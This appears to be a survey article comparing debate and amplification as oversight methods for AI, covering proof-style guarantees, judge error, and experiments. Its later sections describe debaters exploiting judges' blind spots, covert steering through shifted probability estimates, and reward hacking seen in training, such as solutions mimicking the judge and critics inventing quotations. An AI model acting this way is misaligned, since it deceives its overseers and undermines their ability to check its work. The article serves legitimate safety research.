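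The guarantee holds only on average across questions, so Alice could still get away with a few lies, and Bob's winning strategy depends on which strategy Alice uses. The proof also lets Bob's work grow in proportion to 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten, and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected.

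### Letting Bob reject a fragile case

Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol in 2026, in which Bob either rejects Alice's case as too sensitive or picks a subclaim at random. He first calculates how sensitive the combined answer is to errors in the subanswers. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he uses the same calculation to set the probabilities for his random choice. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim.

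Bob calculates a measure called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subanswers that would change the combined answer if they were all reversed. Bob weights the subclaims so that each sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1 and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. That sum is the sensitivity. He then picks subclaims in proportion to their weights. If Alice's claim is false, her wrong subanswers form a sensitive block, so his chance of picking one of them is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. The sensitivity is also the smallest ρ for which the argument is stable.

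In the earlier example of the 99 papers, a majority of 66 disappears only if at least 17 answers are wrong. Bob therefore gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. With a majority of 50, each paper has a weight of 1:

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Wrong answers needed to overturn the majority | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
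| 60 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

With a limit of 4, Bob can reject the first three cases and has to examine the last two. When he examines a case, he catches a lie at least one time in four.

Now suppose that each paper's support rests on 99 further subclaims, and each of those on 99 more. The tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. One debate follows a single path of three choices, so it exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. People can therefore expect to catch the lie within about 64 debates, and 191 debates give them at least a 95% chance. Alice gives 99 answers in each round, or 297 per debate, so 191 debates take about 57,000 answers.

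An honest Alice never loses if she can answer every subquestion and the judge doesn't make mistakes, so a single loss would show that Alice was dishonest. But if training used only one debate per question, a liar could win up to 63 times out of 64. Training would need many debates per question, or a much larger penalty for losing than reward for winning.

This protocol improves on the previous one because its guarantee holds for every question, not just the average one, and Bob's strategy is the same whatever Alice does. Following the rules honestly is each player's best strategy against any opponent, which should also make training more stable.

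The method saves nothing when every subclaim has to be true. With 99 subclaims the sensitivity is 99, so at depth three Bob needs about 970,299 tries, as many as there are leaves. A long computation has this form, as does the file with one suspicious log line. Cutting a computation in half gives two subclaims that must both be true, so the sensitivity is only 2, but a computation with a million steps has about 20 levels, and 2²⁰ is about a million. Alice's claims that intervals contain no factors are just as fragile, and there the protocol lets Bob refuse her whole argument without finding the false claim.

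An honest Alice with a fragile argument also loses and has to look for a sturdier one. Li and colleagues consider this a natural requirement, since people should distrust an argument that relies on vague human judgements and fails if one of them is slightly wrong. Barnes was more sceptical when the 2025 protocol appeared. She had always thought the main problem was recognising sound long arguments, and a rule that rejects everything fragile doesn't help with that. Whether the two protocols solve the problem therefore depends on how many important questions have a sturdy argument. Several independent pieces of evidence can make an argument sturdy, but the debaters and the judge would need some way to know that the evidence is independent.

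### Can another protocol do better?

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same tree if human judgement is a black box. They treat Bob and the judge as one honest checker who can see the entire tree and ask questions about the leaves in any order. If the tree has d levels and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker needs a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ.

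The proof starts with a set of human judgements under which the top answer is right. For a checker who asks m questions, there is always a group of leaves that would reverse the top answer if judged differently, and the checker has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of examining any of them. If that group were judged differently, a checker who asks few questions would usually see the same replies and reach the same verdict, which would now be wrong. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a checker needs at least 52 questions to be right 90% of the time in both situations. The protocol of Li and colleagues needs a small multiple of 64.

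The count includes Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it measures the work of finding a flaw, not only the human effort. Doubly-efficient debate can settle a dispute with one human judgement, but only after the debaters have worked through all the leaves.

The result also assumes that each leaf asks a different question and that the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for particular judgements. Single-prover proofs would require reading the code behind a person's decisions, which Li and colleagues think implausible. They hope that some weaker assumption about how people judge might still allow a better protocol. Another possibility is to use what Bob knows. Their Bob only calculates sensitivities and picks at random, but a real one can often answer the same questions as Alice. Nobody has yet found a way to turn that into a guarantee.

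### What stability would do for amplification

Amplification has no Bob to reject a fragile split, but H can apply the same test. Suppose H accepts a majority only if, according to X, at least 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, and X's answers at lower levels follow the same rule. If the top answer is wrong, at least 17 of its subanswers are wrong. Each of those has at least 17 wrong subanswers of its own, so after three levels at least 17³ = 4,913 of the 970,299 leaves are wrong.

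That is about one leaf in 200, compared with one in a million for the log file. A random check of about 590 leaves would have a 95% chance of finding a mistake. Such mistakes would also come up in ordinary training questions, and X could learn from the corrections. Amplification could then do without the ability to find a rare error, which is the main advantage an opponent gives debate.

However, people need to check questions at every level, not just the leaves, because X doesn't have to derive its answers from the leaves. After distillation, X may answer the top question wrong even if it would answer every question below it correctly. H would notice the mismatch once training sampled the top question and H split it.

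When H splits the range of possible factors in half and asks about each half, the test shows that the split is fragile, because one wrong "no" reverses the conclusion. This gives H a reason to try the fast test for primes instead. The proof that this fast test is reliable is also fragile, because every line has to be right, but it is short enough for people to check in full.

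## Which scheme copes better with mistakes?

Debate copes much better than amplification with a judge's random slips, and having an opponent gives some protection against a model that lies. Lasting blind spots, which lead a judge to the same wrong verdict every time, hurt debate more because training rewards debaters for finding them. A model trained only to imitate people gets no such reward.

### Random slips by the judge

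A question tree with a branching factor of 4 and a depth of 5 has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 nodes. Suppose a person works on each node and gets it wrong 0.1% of the time, and any one error makes the root answer wrong. The chance that nobody makes a mistake is 0.999¹³⁶⁵, or 25.5%, so the full tree fails about 75% of the time. In a debate over the same tree, the judge sees one node at each of the six levels, so the debate fails about 0.6% of the time (1 − 0.999⁶).

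A dishonest debater can't exploit mistakes like these, because nobody knows in advance where the judge will make them. Steering the debate down one path is therefore no better than steering it down any other.

Much of the gap comes from assuming that one error spoils everything. Suppose instead that the four subquestions under each question are separate ways of checking the same thing, and that the person accepts an answer if at least three of them support it. A node's answer is then wrong only if the person slips or at least two of the four subanswers are wrong. If people slip 0.1% of the time, at least two subanswers are wrong only about six times in a million, so errors hardly build up on the way to the root.

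| Chance of a slip at each node | Full tree fails, if any error spoils it | Full tree fails, if one wrong subanswer in four is harmless | Debated path of six nodes fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 75% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1% | Nearly 100% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| 5% | Nearly 100% | 8% | 26% |

With the forgiving rule, the full tree does better than the debate's single path. At every level of the tree, three good subanswers can outvote a bad one, while the debate depends on six judgements in a row.

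Taking the majority vote of several randomly chosen people, as Irving and colleagues suggest, also reduces mistakes. If three people judge each node, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. Even a tree that a single error can spoil then fails only about 0.4% of the time, but it takes 4,095 judgements. The debate takes 18 judgements and fails about 0.002% of the time.

These figures describe people working through a tree or judging a single debate. In training, random mistakes do less damage because they mostly cancel out over many examples. Irving and colleagues note that a supervised model can improve on its training data only by removing unsystematic errors, which include random mistakes. Random mistakes also do limited damage in reinforcement learning. Christiano pointed out in 2016 that an overseer who fails 1% of the time changes the average reward by only about 0.01, so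 a very bad action still scores badly.

### Lasting blind spots

Now suppose that people misjudge the same questions every time. The full tree still contains at least one such question about 75% of the time. The 0.6% figure for debate no longer holds, because a dishonest debater who knows where a misjudged question is can steer towards it. If Alice is defending a false answer, she decides which part of each split is false. She can place the false parts along the route to that question, and Bob has to follow them there.

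Debate then fails about as often as the full tree. It may fail more often, because Alice can choose how to split the question. If she can choose among three trees of this size with independent errors, the chance that at least one contains a misjudged node is about 98%.

Forgiving rules and extra judges help less with errors that people share. Suppose all three judges at a node share one mistake in ten. The majority is then wrong about 100 times in a million instead of three, and the tree that a single error can spoil fails 13% of the time instead of 0.4%.

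Irving and colleagues worry about a blind spot that people share, belief bias, which is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Better judges might help, since earlier research partly predicted belief bias from people's cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Instructions might help too, since people score higher on science tests when the questions are worded to test knowledge instead of belief.

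*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how people judge a model they know is usually right. In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a version of GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. After talking to it, people were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. This group did better than the others when the model was wrong, but the two groups did not differ significantly overall.

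In the second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, which is roughly what H gets by asking X for subquestions. The group with the list was right 73% of the time, and the group without it 74%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

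These experiments used models from 2023 and didn't train any model on the verdicts, so they don't test either scheme directly. They do suggest that people will often accept a confident subanswer from X, and that hearing the other side helps most when X is wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a debate rule that requires Alice's argument to survive some human errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob commits to a test that selects at most a fraction ε of questions, and he can replace the human answers to those questions however he likes. If Alice still wins, her win can't be due to human errors that are no more common than ε. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any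 such set of errors.

The difficulty is deciding what ε is a fraction of. Suppose it is a fraction of the ten million questions that people normally answer. With ε at 0.1%, Bob can overturn 10,000 answers, enough to cover every node of the 1,365-node tree, and an honest Alice loses. If Bob can't overturn answers, a dishonest Alice can still exploit people's errors, since trained debaters may steer the judge towards strange questions that people nearly always get wrong. People could then be right 99.9% of the time in ordinary life and wrong in most debates. The institute could measure errors on the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, but it would still have to assume that people answer those well.

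Supervised amplification doesn't involve a search for questions that people misjudge, so X copies only the mistakes H happens to make on the training questions. This is amplification's main advantage over debate. In the online discussion of the debate paper by Irving and colleagues, Irving explained that neither he nor Christiano wanted to rely on it, because amplification can't be said to have no bad global minima if the safety argument depends on supervised learning. A model that scored best on the training objective might still behave badly, and the argument would depend on training not finding that model.

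Reward-based amplification loses this advantage because X learns to give whatever answers H approves of, including wrong ones that H fails to catch. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in AI-written research. Training against human feedback removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look.

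Christiano also proposed security amplification, a way to handle inputs that reliably make a person fail. Suppose a person behaves badly whenever they read a certain phrase. The system gives each copy of the person only one small piece of a message, such as a single word, and the copies pass on descriptions of what the pieces mean. An attacker would have to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves, even though they choose their wording partly at random. Christiano later wrote that this technique can't work on its own.

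Debate's nearest equivalent is to limit debaters to short statements. Bob can also warn the judge about an attack before it is complete. Christiano thought short statements helped but didn't solve the problem.

### Wrong answers from the model

Even with a judge who makes no mistakes, amplification can go wrong because H relies on X's subanswers. Suppose each copy of X gives a bad reply 1% of the time, and H consults ten copies and can't recover from a bad one. H then gives a bad answer 9.6% of the time. Distillation trains X to imitate H, so in the next round each copy is wrong 9.6% of the time and H is wrong 63% of the time. One more round brings the figure close to 100%. If each copy instead started with one bad reply in a million, this would take only four more rounds.

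Christiano's remedy, reliability amplification, uses several copies for each decision:

1. Three copies discuss the question, and each proposes an answer.
2. Each copy votes for all the proposals it approves of.
3. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

With a 1% error rate, two of the three copies are bad only about 0.03% of the time, and the vote then probably fails. Exactly one copy is bad about 2.9% of the time. If the system picked one of the three proposals at random in those cases, the overall error rate would stay at 1%. The method therefore depends on whether good copies can recognise good answers.

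If the two good copies always reject the bad proposal, only the 0.03% error rate per decision remains. Ten such decisions in a row go wrong about 0.3% of the time, which is below the initial 1%, so the next round improves further. If the good copies sometimes fail to reject the bad proposal, errors still grow from round to round unless it wins fewer than about one vote in 42.

A simple majority vote isn't enough because many questions have more than one good answer. Christiano gives the example of 99 good answers and one bad one, where the copies choose among them at random. If copies with different good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, the error rate can't fall below 1%. For a task with several steps, the copies also have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue. The discussion leaves each copy less time to think about the question itself, which makes it somewhat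 less capable.

The vote corrects only random errors. If X gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, all three copies agree on it. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make many of the same errors, because the systems share weights, training data and methods. They argue that neither debate nor amplification has a good way to combine subanswers whose errors are related. In their example, ten papers each give evidence that a new model is safe, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, so the combined evidence is weaker than it looks.

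*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) measured how often judging models repeat a mistake from the material they receive. In simulated court cases, the researchers planted an error in the lawyers' material and also gave the judges access to the correct record. The judges repeated the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). They named and corrected it in only 9% of cases with ordinary instructions, and in 25% when reminded of their duty. The low error rate doesn't show that the judges checked the record, since they may have remembered the case.

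In amplification, a model that combines subanswers in this way would usually keep a planted error out of the top answer. But it would rarely identify the bad subanswer, so X would learn nothing about its mistake from that question.

Debate doesn't compound errors the way iterated amplification does. The debaters train on verdicts about arguments that the judge has just seen, so a wrong answer in one round doesn't become the training target for the next. But a debater's mistakes still matter, and so does the choice of which ones the judge hears about.

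### Wrong answers that agree with each other

Several models may meet amplification's target, which is to answer every question as H would with help from the model, X. Suppose H judges whether study A is reliable by asking X whether study B, which found the same thing, is reliable, and judges study B by asking X about study A. If X says "yes" to both, H does too, and training has nothing to correct. The same is true if X says "no" to both.

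Each consistent set of answers is a fixed point, and HCH may have many. In a comment on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a reader suggested a strange one, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique solution if a chain of questions can go on forever. He thought someone would have to work to rule out bad solutions, and he wouldn't count on a method finding the right one by itself.

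The usual way to rule out such loops is to require each subquestion to be smaller than the question above it. In the prime-counting example, each range is half the size of the last, so every chain ends at a number that a person can check. But few everyday questions have an obvious size. Another reader suggested that H pass down a record of the questions so far, so that a copy could notice the loop and reply that it had made no progress. The copies looking at studies A and B would then have to read one of the studies.

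A debate of limited length always ends with a person making a direct judgement. If Alice supports study A with study B and study B with study A, Bob can point out the circle to a judge who has seen the whole path. He can't do this if the circle is longer than the debate. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that a question can't be settled in the time available, and would reward a debater who argues this successfully. The opponent can respond by settling the question. But debate would be useless if claims of ignorance won too easily.

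Having a person judge the last claim directly keeps the reasoning from being circular, but the result then depends on how that person reads the claim. A false answer that is consistent only with itself usually fails this test, but one that relies on the judge's blind spot passes.

### Mistakes that an opponent can pick out

When a conclusion rests on several weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues would have Alice state her confidence in each piece, so that Bob can attack a weak point only if she has overstated it. Wei Dai objected that this still favours Bob, because Alice has limited time and her estimates will often be off. Even if she is honest and well calibrated, she will be too confident about as often as she is too cautious. Bob can pick half of her points, think about each for twice as long as she did, and attack the one she overstated most.

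Suppose Alice gives 20 estimates, each typically off by five percentage points in either direction. Her errors nearly cancel, so the average is off by only about one point. But her largest overstatement is usually about nine points, and Bob shows that one to the judge. A judge who treats it as typical will reject a sound conclusion.

Dai thought this put answers with many weak lines of support at a disadvantage. Alice could try to show that she had done as well as anyone could in the time, but the judge would need to know what good reasoning under a time limit looks like. Dai saw a similar problem in amplification, which also needs an account of good reasoning to guide its copies.

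Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix the problem. He also suggested borrowing a step from amplification. Researchers could train a model to predict how a debate about each point would end, and the system could combine all 20 predictions instead of letting the result depend on the one point Bob attacks. One bad estimate would then be only one of 20. This is close to H combining subanswers, except that each subanswer is a predicted verdict.

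An ordinary debate also penalizes Alice for admitting an honest mistake. Dai asked what would happen to a debater who changed its mind after thinking longer, and under the basic rules it would lose. Using a new pair of debaters at each step removes this penalty, because Alice₃ can withdraw a claim that Alice₂ got wrong and still win her own round. But the judge then has to give a verdict on every step, so the judge's blind spots have more chances to affect the result.

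### Deliberate deception

The two schemes give a model different reasons to lie. In amplification, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, a copy of the model X answers a subquestion on its own and has no lie to defend. A debater is rewarded for persuading the judge, so on a question that people misjudge, training pushes both debaters towards the wrong answer.

The reward itself can also encourage deception. When a debater can only win or lose, a player who is behind has nothing to lose by taking risks. If honest play is certain to lose narrowly and a misleading claim works 10% of the time, the reward favors making the misleading claim.

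Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give Alice a score between −1 and 1 and Bob the opposite score. If honest play now scores −0.2, and the misleading claim scores 0.5 when it works and −0.8 when Bob exposes it, the misleading claim averages −0.67 and honesty is better. However, the judge must then grade debates consistently, which is harder than picking a winner.

A debater can expose a false claim only if it can check the claim. A reader of the debate paper pointed out that Alice could run a large computation before the debate and lie about the result. If Bob hasn't run it, he can't refute her in time. Having one model play both sides makes the debaters equally skilled, but they may still have run different computations.

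Amplification's independent copies offer little protection against a model that deliberately deceives. They share weights, so they can all follow the same plan without communicating, in which case H will see only answers that agree. Reliability amplification assumes that bad copies are rare and no cleverer than the good ones. Christiano warned that a group of two people and one malicious superintelligence would probably be beyond help. Debate at least rewards one copy for exposing another.

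A debater who wins with the right answer can still influence the judge's other beliefs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice is right that it is, but she could make her case with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which the debaters weren't asked about.

Holland and colleagues study this in the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice states a probability at each step. The rules have to allow for small sampling errors, so she can shift every estimate slightly in a direction that depends on the hidden fact. In the least sensitive case they cover (K = 1), a shift of up to about 0.04 percentage points hardly affects her chance of winning. Each shift reveals little, but the total information grows with the number of steps and the square of the shift. With shifts of that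 size, a debate of several million steps can reveal a large part of the hidden fact. The theorem measures the information in the transcript, but people might not notice it or draw the conclusion Alice wants.

Their partial remedy is to let Bob challenge a consistent drift over many steps, even if each step passes on its own. The judge has to examine at least 256 steps before this catches shifts that the ordinary rules let through, and 100 times as many to catch shifts ten times smaller. The check reduces the savings in the judge's time that made this kind of debate attractive.

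Amplification leaves less room for this kind of steering if H writes the subquestions, because H then decides what evidence to look at. But if H asks X what to ask next, X could steer H toward thinking about maintenance by suggesting subquestions about inspection records and repair budgets, even if every copy of X answered them truthfully.

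## What have experiments found?

Researchers have tested debate far more often than amplification, and the debate experiments are of two kinds. In inference experiments, fixed models argue before a judge, and researchers measure how often the judge decides correctly. In training experiments, the models learn from the judge's verdicts, and researchers measure how good their answers become. Only training lets a model learn which errors the judge tends to miss. The training results are also the most useful for comparing debate with amplification, because amplification is a training method.

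### Amplification on toy tasks and books

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy tasks in 2018. For each one, the hand-written stand-in for H supplied examples of how to split the questions:

| Question for X | How H splits it | Examples from H |
|---|---|---|
| Where does an item end up after many repeats of a fixed shuffle? | Asks about half the repeats, twice | 7,000 |
| What is the value of a variable in a chain of definitions? | Looks up its definition and asks for the variables in it | 6,000 |
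| What is the label of the group that contains an item? | Asks for an item nearer the labelled one, then asks about that item | 20,000 |
| How far apart are two points in a network? | Asks for the first point on the route, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| What do all the table entries that match a pattern add up to? | Fills one blank in the pattern with 0, then with 1, and adds the results | 10,000 |

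Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers to learn these tasks. Amplification learned them almost as fast with less than 1/400 as many examples from H.

Accuracy dropped somewhat at each level. X always did slightly worse than H with X's help, because X was imitating that combination. H with X's help did slightly worse on a question than X did on the easier questions below it, because H needed several correct subanswers at once. X still learned the tasks at full size.

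But the setup removed most of the difficulties that worry critics of amplification. H never split a question badly, and when it asked about a basic fact, such as where one shuffle moves an item, it received the correct answer immediately. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

OpenAI tried a similar method with real people and real text in 2021. A version of GPT-3 learned to summarise short passages of a book, then groups of those summaries, until it had summarised the whole book. People rating a summary could compare it with the shorter texts it came from, so they didn't need to read the book. Readers who knew the books rated about 5% of the summaries as highly as human-written ones. Many of the others covered the main events but read like lists. This shows that people can supervise the parts of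 a long task, but a program divided the books, so the experiment didn't test whether people can break a hard question into parts.

### Debates about digits

Irving and colleagues' 2018 debate experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few bright pixels. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six and chose between the two claims. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

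The liar had to name a digit before the first pixel was revealed. When Irving and colleagues dropped that rule and let the liar win if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This supports the idea behind cross-examination, that a debater who can change their claim during the debate is much harder to beat.

The judge's remaining mistakes tended to involve missing strokes. A liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, because the players could reveal only bright pixels and an honest player could not show that a stroke was missing. Ought's experts had the same trouble when a film review lacked a link in the argument, because no quotation could show that it was missing.

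A search program chose each pixel in this experiment after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge. Neither player learned anything, so the result shows the outcome of strong play rather than what training would produce.

### Does a debate help a weaker judge?

Early language debate experiments had poor results. In 2022, short debates about reading-comprehension questions didn't make judges more accurate, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

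Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, they hired members of New York University's debate team to argue about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. Only the debaters had read the story, and they could show the judge verified quotations from it. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges did significantly better after debates, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. GPT-4 was not yet good enough at debating to give the same benefit.

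In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated the test with stronger prompting. As the models got better at winning debates, the judge got better at finding the truth. With consultancy, the judge got worse as the consultants became more persuasive. But the judge model believed its consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy easy for debate to beat.

Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind, included tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate was not significantly better than asking the weak judge directly, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the earlier gains came from passing on text the judge lacked, not from better checking.

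They then looked for conditions under which debate does help with checking. Alice solves a problem, and Bob says whether he agrees. The judge, a weaker model, sees the problem and solution and decides whether the solution is right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The table compares debate with a consultancy in which Alice defends her own solution and nobody replies. The gains are in points on a score that equally weights recognising right and wrong solutions.

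| Debaters | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone, debater and judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

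A stronger debater isn't enough. The last pair has a wider gap in solving ability than the Qwen pair that gained 14 points. Pairs gained when Bob was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what Bob said. In the two pairs that gained nothing, Bob was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and the judge checked far less once it had Bob's opinion to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the theory that an opponent helps only to the extent that it can find the error.

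In the pairs that improved, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often. Extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

Carro and colleagues tested models and also had 507 people judge pairs of statements about unfamiliar technologies, such as "mirror life". About half started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The share of human judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, the share did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

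Those figures are less impressive than they look, because judges who merely lost faith in a false belief and started guessing would also have moved up towards 50%. Debate left them less than eight points above that. A weighted vote among several human judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. When the judges were language models, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance.

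Researchers have also tested a version with no opponent, in which one model questions another about the parts of its argument, somewhat as H questions X. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports simulations of this on very hard exam questions. The answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

### What happens when models train on the verdicts?

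In 2024, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model by having it debate itself, and the judge's accuracy rose by about 4%. Because the researchers assigned the answers that the debaters defended, the study could show that the judge chose better, but not that the model had learned to give better answers.

Two studies from 2026 let Alice write her own answer to mathematics problems. In one, Wells, Velja and colleagues' *Research update* (2026), a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters played both debaters, and a much smaller Llama model judged. Debate training raised Alice's accuracy more than consultancy did, but less than training on the true answers. When a Qwen model of the same size as the debaters judged, the methods' results were hard to tell apart.

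Meanwhile the judge got worse, rejecting more and more correct solutions as Bob learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version, Bob learned to agree with Alice at first and then argue against her in the final statement, when she could no longer reply. Alice kept improving, presumably because a better solution still gave her a better chance. These results come from a single training run of each kind.

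Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran the larger study. Reward hacking means that a model learns to exploit mistakes in whatever scores it. Their Alice and Bob were one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't learn during training. The problems resembled those of a hard American school competition. The training went as follows:

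1. Alice writes a solution, with private reasoning that nobody else sees.
2. Bob writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest.

The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison where they trained Alice on them. In another comparison, they trained her without Bob.

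| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no Bob | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while reward keeps rising |
| Judge, with Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its best |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers. That is only about two percentage points, and the researchers note that they overstate their confidence in the difference because they count several attempts at the same problem as independent. Lasting accuracy matters more than peak accuracy, because nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop if the right answers are unknown.

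Without Bob, Alice learned to write comments in her solution as if she were the judge, and she did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's own reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, she didn't learn to do this, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

In early runs with no word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict the players. They had also told Bob to confirm correct solutions, which he often did early in training. By the end he rarely conceded, since his reward depended on Alice losing.

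When the researchers weakened the judge by removing most of its reasoning, Bob began inventing quotations and errors. A rebuttal from Alice then raised the weak judge's accuracy almost to that of the stronger judge without a rebuttal.

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on the true answers. He learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Being able to find a mistake therefore doesn't guarantee being able to persuade a weaker judge that it exists.

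None of these debates had more than four turns, and Kenton's judge ruled on Alice's final answer instead of one disputed step. These experiments test whether a critic makes a judge harder to fool, but not whether one line of debate can replace a whole question tree.

### Does the critic have to learn?

Debate is appealing in theory mostly because the opponent learns to find whatever the other debater learns to hide. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) suggests that a fixed critic may do nearly as well. The team imitated training by choosing among many samples instead of updating a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which came to about 52,500 responses and $500. The team then picked the solutions that did best with a weaker judge.

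When the judge had no critic on programming questions, the solutions it liked best were less often correct. Adding an ordinary critique fixed this. Picking the strongest critiques instead made no measurable difference to accuracy on programming, logic puzzles or formal proofs. A rebuttal helped on programming and logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential that Bob, the critic, trains alongside Alice. In their preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic.

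The difference may come from how strongly each method optimizes. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 samples can only find tricks the model already uses occasionally, while long training can develop new ones that a fixed critic has never encountered. Arcadia Alignment also suspects that its selection was too weak to show the benefit, and its main results cover only 28 questions. The actual training runs are therefore better evidence, though they are preliminary.

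If a fixed critic is enough, H can get most of debate's benefit in amplification by asking a copy of X, "What is wrong with this answer?" But if the critic has to learn by competing, ordinary amplification has no equivalent to this.

### Systems with parts of both

The model in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) learned to write proofs with the help of a verifier that looks for flaws in them. A further check tests whether the flaws the verifier reports are real. Li and colleagues call this training "debate-like" because the proof, the critique and the critique of the critique resemble a three-turn debate.

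The system also resembles amplification in its cycle of slow work followed by distillation. Its developers used extra computation on verification to label proofs that were too hard for a single check, then trained the verifier on those labels. But the extra work was more checking, not a tree of subquestions. The model did very well on competition mathematics. The result shows that critics can train critics on proofs, but not how much of the success came from the debate-like part and how much from the cycle.

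In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models on prover-estimator debate, in which Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and Bob estimates their probabilities instead of attacking them. The questions were about long stories, and stronger commercial models checked the final subclaims. Neither side learned much, as Bob's estimates did not improve steadily and Alice's average reward stayed near or below zero.

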